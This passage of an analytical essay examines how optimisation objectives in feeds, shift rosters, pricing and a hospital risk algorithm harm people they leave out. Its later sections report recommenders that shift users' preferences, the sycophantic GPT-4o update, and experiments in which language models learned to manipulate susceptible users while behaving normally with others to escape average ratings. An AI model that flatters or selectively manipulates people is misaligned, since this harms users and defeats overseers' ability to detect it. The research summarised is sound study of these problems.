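| Deliveroo's ranking | Attendance and work at peak times | Reasons for absence | Riders who were ill or on strike | Yes, in court |
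| YouTube's watch time | Hours viewed | Whether people were glad they had watched | Some viewers | Perhaps, by one executive's account |
| Facebook's point system | Comments, reshares and reactions | Accuracy and civility | Users, and probably public debate | Mixed: activity held up, but many users thought their feeds had got worse |
| Apps popular with teenagers | Time spent | Sleep and self-control | Some young users | Yes, later, in settlements |
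| Staples' online prices | Profit, apparently | What customers could afford | Customers far from a rival's shop | No sign of it |
| Instacart's price tests | Retailers' sales or profit | Equal treatment of shoppers | Shoppers who got the higher prices | It ended the tests after an outcry |
| ZipRecruiter's single price | Revenue per employer quoted | The benefit to customers | New employers, who paid $150 a month more | No, it earned more |

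The broadband and ride-hailing cases are missing because it isn't clear what those companies maximised.

The operator was most likely to lose where it harmed people it depended on. Tired staff and irritated users eventually hurt the operator, whereas a higher price moves money from the customer to the seller. The operator's losses generally came late, and an ordinary test would have missed them.

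Facebook has unusually good evidence of this. It gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that penalise low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop for academics and people from seven large platforms. They say that companies typically test a feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that followed this practice would have judged the change a success and removed the quality terms.

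### Adding a term

Companies have tried three kinds of repair. The most common is to add the missing good to the formula:

maximise *f*(*x*) + *w* × *g*(*x*)

Here *f* is the old objective, *g* scores the good it left out and *w* is a weight. Large platforms already do this with what Cunningham and colleagues call quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Another signal is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. A Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed following tended to be much better than those that appealed to only one side.

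Choosing the weight is surprisingly hard. Ranking formulas usually add up their terms, which works badly in the feed with 100 slots. If the site maximises *x* + *w* × *y*, any *w* below 1 fills the feed with attention-holding posts and any *w* above 1 fills it with informative ones. The true value is 10 either way. Real feeds change more gradually because some posts are both gripping and informative, but the same effect explains why a small penalty for short shifts changed nothing and a slightly larger one changed several at once.

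A wrong weight does less damage in a formula with diminishing returns. If the site maximises √*x* + *w* × √*y* and sets *w* to 0.5 when it should be 1, it ends up with 80 attention-holding posts and 20 informative ones. The true value is then 13.4, only 5 per cent below the best possible.

Adding a term also doesn't protect goods that nobody has thought of. Stray and colleagues point out that a system's designers first fix the problems most visible to them, which favours their own concerns and those of their friends. Thomas and Uminsky recommend judging performance by several metrics, since it is harder to game all of them. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. But they also warn against combining the metrics into a single score, and a program that sorts posts needs one,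 so their advice is easier to apply in management than in software.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective as conditions change. At each review, the person names the goods that matter most at the margin, and the machine pursues those until the next review. In the feed example, the site would reward attention-holding posts until they filled half the slots and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with the reviews. The method also requires somebody who can see what people currently lack and is free to act on it. Facebook's staff could often see what was lacking, but Zuckerberg wouldn't accept a fix that noticeably lowered the metric.

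### Imposing a limit

Instead of giving the omitted good a weight, an operator or a government can set a level that the system has to respect:

maximise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≥ limit

If the site must keep at least 40 informative posts, it will show exactly 40, and the true value will be 14.07, almost the best possible. A minimum of 5 would give only 12.0. Limits like these are easier to explain and enforce than weights, and they apply no matter how much the system might gain by breaking them. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers who can't measure performance well enough to reward it tend to rely on rules about what workers may not do.

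The main weakness of a limit is that the system isn't rewarded for doing better than it, as with Amazon's plan to raise the work rate until injuries reached a chosen level. Somebody also has to list everything that needs protecting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine could hold every omitted good constant, any gain in the metric would be a real gain, but they admit that this is difficult when there are many goods and some are unknown.

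Research on pricing shows that a limit can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Take a seller with no costs, 200 better-off customers and 60 poorer ones. The most that the better-off customers would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and for the poorer ones it is between $0 and $30. A regulator limits the difference between the two groups' prices:

| Largest gap allowed | Better-off price | Poorer price | Better-off buyers | Poorer buyers | Profit | Consumer surplus |
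|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $50 | $15 | 100 | 30 | $5,450 | $2,725 |
| $25 | $45 | $20 | 110 | 20 | $5,350 | $3,125 |
| $0 | $50 | $50 | 100 | 0 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

The moderate limit helps customers as a group but not the poorer ones, because the seller narrows the price gap partly by raising the lower price. If no gap is allowed, the seller stops selling to poorer customers altogether.

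Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) found this pattern more generally in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*. In their model, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, making prices slightly more equal across customer groups always increases social welfare (profit plus consumer surplus), but making them too equal can reduce it. Requiring the groups to buy or benefit more equally always reduces welfare.

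A regulator can't achieve every kind of fairness at once. In the table, half of each group buys when there is no limit, so access is equal but prices differ. When prices are equal, half of one group buys and nobody in the other does. According to *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024), Cohen and colleagues proved that no two of the four definitions of fairness they studied can hold together.

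Where the limit goes in the software also matters. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) compares two designs. A seller can estimate demand accurately and then restrict the prices, or it can adjust the demand estimates so that the usual search for profit produces fairer prices. When the two groups are about the same size and have paid similar prices in the past, a small amount of price fairness helps customers more if it is applied to the estimates, while a small amount of equal access helps them more if it is applied to the final prices.

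Requiring the demand model to be equally accurate for both groups, a standard idea from machine learning, did worse. It left two possible solutions, one that helped customers and one that hurt them. These results come mostly from a simplified model with two groups. When Elmachtoub and colleagues tried the designs on real vaccine-pricing data, restricting the final prices was clearly better for equal access, but no design was clearly best for the other kinds of fairness.

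### Asking people directly

The remaining repair replaces a guess about what people want with their own answer:

maximise the predicted answer to a question such as "Is this post worth your time?"

The prediction is necessary because hardly anyone answers surveys about individual posts, and a feed has to rank thousands that nobody has rated. But one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate only weakly with people's real answers, at about 0.2. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the model will pick which of two posts a person would rate higher about 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Small advantages can still add up over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

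Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. For example, users often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale, nearly everyone picks 4 or 5, so YouTube has used options that run from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose wording that produces convenient answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

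Asking people about their lives in general avoids some of this but rarely detects a change. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in well-being. This result is hard to reconcile with the company's original case for the change. The ranking could still have done harm by changing what everyone posts, which such a comparison can't detect.

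Companies can also let people adjust the system themselves, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any ranking control besides following accounts. According to a Meta document quoted in a lawsuit, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. The few who do use controls provide useful information. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. These signals are easier to manipulate than surveys of a random sample, since some people report an opponent's posts just to make them less visible.

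Stray and colleagues propose asking people later, when they have had time to think. A platform could show someone a summary of their past month's use and ask how well it matched their goals. This would reveal some of the regret that an immediate rating misses, but each person would give only one answer a month about thousands of posts, and the company would still have to work out which posts caused the regret.

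All these methods also depend on asking the right people. A survey of a navigation app's users won't reach the residents of a street the app has filled with traffic, and a survey of shoppers won't reach the assistant who closed the shop at midnight and opened it again at six.

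## Whether these cases are failures of alignment

Suppose the shop does ask the assistant who closed at midnight and opened at six what she thinks of her roster. If tired staff have been costing the shop sales, her answer gives the owner a reason of his own to change the formula. If the roster harms only her, he can ignore her answer without losing money.

An operator makes a mistake when it picks a metric that doesn't serve the operator's purpose. It has a conflict of interest when the system serves it well but harms somebody else. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether a purely self-interested operator would keep its objective function if it knew all the effects. Information can in principle correct a mistake, but a conflict of interest tends to last until somebody penalises the operator for the harm.

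### A health programme that predicted costs

American health care provides a clear example of a mistake. Many health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments, and they use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

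The software gave each patient a risk score. The top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The software went wrong because it used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care they would need. Race was not one of its inputs, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White one. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including transport, work and childcare,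 lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own biases.

To see how much the choice of label mattered (the label is the outcome a model learns to predict), they trained three new models on the same data. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest:

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
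|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one. A hospital that checked only the models' accuracy would have had little reason to worry, because all three appear reasonably accurate on every outcome.

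The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84 per cent, without any change to the inputs or the training method. The test used stored records, so it shows that the new label ranked patients more fairly, but not that more Black patients received care.

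These programmes exist partly to save money, which they do by preventing emergencies, even though they increase spending on things like home help. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs rather than total costs. The model trained on total costs captured 18.7 per cent of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5 per cent for the model trained on avoidable costs, and it also selected fewer Black patients. At least part of the harm came from a choice that was worse even for saving money.

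### Mistakes and conflicts in shifts, feeds and prices

Few of the other cases are so clear. Shop rosters seem to involve both a mistake and a conflict of interest, and a rough calculation shows how. At Gap's average of $125 of sales per hour of labour, the invented shop with 28 staff-hours would sell $3,500 of goods a day. If steadier shifts raised sales by 3.3 per cent, as in the Gap experiment, the shop would sell about $115 more and keep perhaps $58 of that after paying for the goods. Lengthening the two evening shifts to four hours costs $30, so a fully informed owner would do it if it brought the whole gain. He would not pay $60 to lengthen the two-hour lunch shifts, or $120 to keep four people in all day. On these figures, the short evening shifts are a mistake and the short lunch shifts are a conflict of interest.

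Feeds mix mistakes and conflicts of interest in a different way. Promoting clickbait that drives readers away is a mistake, and YouTube apparently corrected one when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. Facebook's point system may have started as a mistake too, but that description became less convincing after the company's own staff had warned it about the effects. It could still be right if executives misjudged what was good for Facebook in the long run, which outsiders can't easily tell. The platforms earned advertising money when a teenager stayed on for an extra hour after midnight, which looks like a conflict of interest.

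The lawsuits complicate this because they changed the companies' interests. Once compulsive use could cost Meta billions of dollars, a formula that encouraged it might be bad for Meta as well. An objective function that was a conflict of interest can therefore become a mistake, even if the software and its effect on users stay the same. Laws that make a shop pay for late changes to shifts alter its interests in the same way.

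Pricing is the clearest conflict of interest among these cases. ZipRecruiter wanted to raise revenue, measured revenue, and succeeded. A better measure of what the company wanted would not have helped its customers, because the extra revenue came from them. A pricing formula can still be wrong for the seller if it ignores customers' goodwill, but correcting that error protects customers only from prices high enough to hurt the seller.

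### Whether narrow systems are easier to align

Stray thinks aligning narrow systems with the people they affect is much easier than aligning AGI, because builders can learn from how existing narrow systems behave in practice. Researchers worry that a very capable machine would take a badly stated goal literally, with disastrous results. But Stray argues that people are always supervising the systems that produce feeds and rosters, and are "free to change the objective function as needed". He wants organisations to keep asking whether their goals are still right, as well as how to reach them, which is called double-loop learning.

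The health programme partly supports him. Researchers found the fault in a working system, measured it and greatly reduced it by changing one part. But they needed unusually good access to find it. The cost records showed hardly any difference between the groups at a given score, and the bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

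Human supervision didn't help much either. Doctors had the final say on many patients, but 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 per cent that picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

Detection may come to require less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the same three labels and could identify the one that minimised bias using only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. The method still requires somebody to have recorded the alternatives, as hospitals do with diagnoses. A shop has no record of the evening class an employee gave up.

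Slow effects are also hard to learn from. At the rate YouTube was changing its system in 2016, a harm that takes two years to appear would show up about 300 changes later, and nobody looking at the totals could tell which change caused it. A company can run a two-year experiment for a few changes, as Facebook did with its quality terms, but not for all of them. It can also plan for the delay only if it expects one.

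The most serious difficulty is that some operators saw the effects and didn't act. Facebook refused fixes that would noticeably lower its metric, and Amazon's managers rejected a longer pause in discipline for slow workers. Stray is right that they were free to change the objective. His argument shows why narrow systems are easier to correct, but operators also need a reason to correct them. The argument works best for mistakes the operator can measure, and it barely addresses conflicts of interest.

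### Objections to the word "alignment"

If much of the harm comes from conflicts of interest, the word "misalignment" may be unnecessary. Employers wanted cheap labour and shops wanted high prices long before they had software. Calling the harm misalignment can also make a dispute about power look like an engineering problem, to be solved by the company that employs the engineers.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, make a related criticism. They point out that to call a system aligned, you have to say what is being aligned and with what, and that researchers give incompatible answers. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers intend. Under Social Judiciousness, it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. (Their third meaning concerns whether future machines might take control from people.) A feed that maximises clicks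 and addicts its users can be aligned in the first sense and misaligned in the second. They argue that using the same word for these different meanings makes disagreements about values sound like a technical question.

This describes the pricing cases well. The software did what Staples wanted, so somebody who calls the prices misaligned must mean that Staples should have wanted something else, and they have to argue for that on grounds of fairness.

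But the objection goes too far if it treats every case as a conflict of interest. Nobody gained from sending healthier patients to the health programme ahead of sicker ones, and the hospital, the manufacturer and the patients would all have accepted a better label. The omitted-goods theorem also applies whether the operator left something out through ignorance or on purpose. "Alignment" is a useful word for the gap between a formula and somebody's wishes, as long as people who use it say whose wishes they mean.

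### Whether feeds make people more predictable

All of this assumes that people's wishes stay the same while the system tries to satisfy them. But in *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system designed to maximise clicks can change people's preferences, as well as learn them, so that people become more predictable. He suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

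An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of varied posts. The same user clicks on only 20 per cent of the first five outraged political posts, but then becomes absorbed and clicks on 50 per cent of the rest. Over the first five posts, variety produces 1.5 clicks on average and outrage produces 1. Over twenty posts, variety produces 6 and outrage produces 8.5. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click will show varied posts, while one that maximises clicks over all twenty will show outraged ones, though neither formula contains a term for changing anyone's mind.

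The system benefits from users whose tastes lead to more clicks. Predictability helps because it makes those clicks easier to get, but it isn't quite enough on its own, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and of no value to the platform.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a program would exploit an opportunity like this when its designers hadn't meant it to. In one simple game, a program could take half a point in the current round but would then lose a full point in the next. They trained programs to maximise only the current round's score, and with the baseline method the programs nearly always took the half-point, as intended. Then they added an outer procedure that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this procedure,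 the programs often gave up the half-point, because copies that happened to do so scored higher in later rounds and were therefore kept.

They also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Simulated users became more interested in a topic after seeing an article about it at the top of the page, and they visited more or less often depending on whether they liked that article. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by changing users' interests or by driving away users whose clicks were hard to predict.

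With the outer procedure, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The procedure increased the drift only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the effect. Rotating the programs between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

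Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so it can't show that real users behave this way. It shows only that if they do, a change in the training method can make a program exploit the drift. The outer procedure resembles what a company does when it tries many versions of its feed and keeps the ones with the best engagement after several months. The company is also selecting for slow effects on users, whatever its engineers intended.

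In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders that plan ahead. They note that companies including YouTube and Meta had begun using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and can maximise engagement over a long period. In their simulation, such a recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, so removing long-term planning does not fully prevent the effect.

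They then looked for a way to discourage this. Since people's tastes change anyway, the difficulty is deciding which changes to blame on the recommender. Their answer was to estimate how each user's preferences would have developed with random recommendations, and to compare:

shift = value of the chosen items to the user as they are now − value of the same items to the user as they would have been

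They add this up over time. If a month of political posts is worth 9 to someone who has been reading them, and would have been worth 4 to the same person had they not been, the shift is 5. On a score that accounts for these shifts, the recommender that planned ahead did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than one penalised during training for causing shifts. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

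Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the measure. It flags any large departure from the random path, so it would also penalise a recommender that gave somebody a lifelong love of opera. The simulated users also followed an economic model of how tastes change, which may not describe real people.

There is little evidence from real systems. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tried to measure this in Amazon book ratings using Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how much effort a user needs to show the system that their tastes have changed. The barrier rose over time among the users covered, but these were only people who had changed their preferences. A higher barrier might also mean that the software was slow to detect changes in taste, not that users'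 tastes had hardened.

Experiments on shopping sites show that recommendations influence what people buy. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which two common algorithms led each customer to buy a wider variety of products but made customers' purchases more alike. This change in behaviour may or may not reflect a change in taste. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer to showing Russell's mechanism, because switching on the algorithmic feed changed some political views. But it didn't test whether people had become easier to predict, or whether the system gained from the change. The mechanism is possible, and simulated recommenders do exploit it, but nobody seems to have shown a real one doing so.

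### Functional misalignment

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) treats changing preferences as one part of a larger problem. It defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and what people want, need or value. The mismatch is "functional" because the system works as designed. Better predictions therefore won't help and may make things worse, and knowing how a feed works doesn't protect its users.

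She describes three mechanisms. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about reactions. What the system shows people then affects their behaviour, which becomes its next training data. Across millions of users, these feedback loops produce effects that nobody chose, such as polarisation.

Her best example, the MusicLab experiment, involves no personalisation. Visitors to a website rated songs by unknown artists and could download them. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few became far more popular than the rest, and the most popular songs differed between copies of the site. Lerman says that quality was a poor predictor of success. The experimenters put it more mildly, reporting that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Still, the experiment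 shows that a feedback loop can magnify small chance differences even when the formula only counts downloads.

Lerman concludes that adding terms to an engagement-maximising objective can't protect some goods. She names stable preferences, diverse information, and protection from unpredictable and unequal outcomes. She argues that these depend on the feedback loop, so somebody has to restrict the loop itself.

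The shopping experiment gives her some support. A company could add a term that rewards variety for each customer and see it rise without noticing that its customers were converging on the same products. To prevent that, the term would have to measure variety across all customers, which is hard for software that scores one customer's page at a time.

As a general rule, though, her conclusion is too strong. She supports it with an argument rather than a proof or an experiment. In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for changing people's preferences, and the preferences changed less, which is almost exactly what she considers impossible. Facebook also reduced misinformation by changing weights while still ranking by engagement. Lerman herself cites the experiment by Stray and colleagues in which new rankings slightly reduced polarisation, though the effect was so small that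 either side could claim it.

Adding new terms to an algorithm's objective may reduce harms that someone has learned to measure, while restricting its feedback loop may also reduce some that nobody has. For example, the European Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. This would remove one way that a user's reaction to a video affects which video comes next, without anyone having to estimate how much harm that effect causes.

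### The flattering GPT-4o update

General-purpose chatbots offer one test of whether these lessons apply beyond feeds, rosters and prices, because their developers also train them to score well on a formula. Krueger and colleagues warned that any system trained on people's feedback could improve its score by changing what people want instead of serving them better.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which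 had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The episode resembles Facebook's in some ways. A thumbs-up and a "like" are both quick reactions, and the new term upset a balance that an older one had maintained. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the users' response.

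The update was mainly a mistake, since OpenAI reversed it within days, and the speed of the reversal supports Stray's view that operators can learn from systems in use. The flattery was blatant enough for users to post examples, which helped. A subtler version could have lasted much longer. The account of what happened is OpenAI's own, and because the company made several changes at once, nobody outside can tell how much the ratings contributed.

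Experiments fill part of that gap. A few months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from users simulated by a language model. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else, so an average rating would have revealed little of the problem. Real people, however, may be harder to identify or fool.

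In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding flattery, and the other person in the conflict would have no way to rate the answers.
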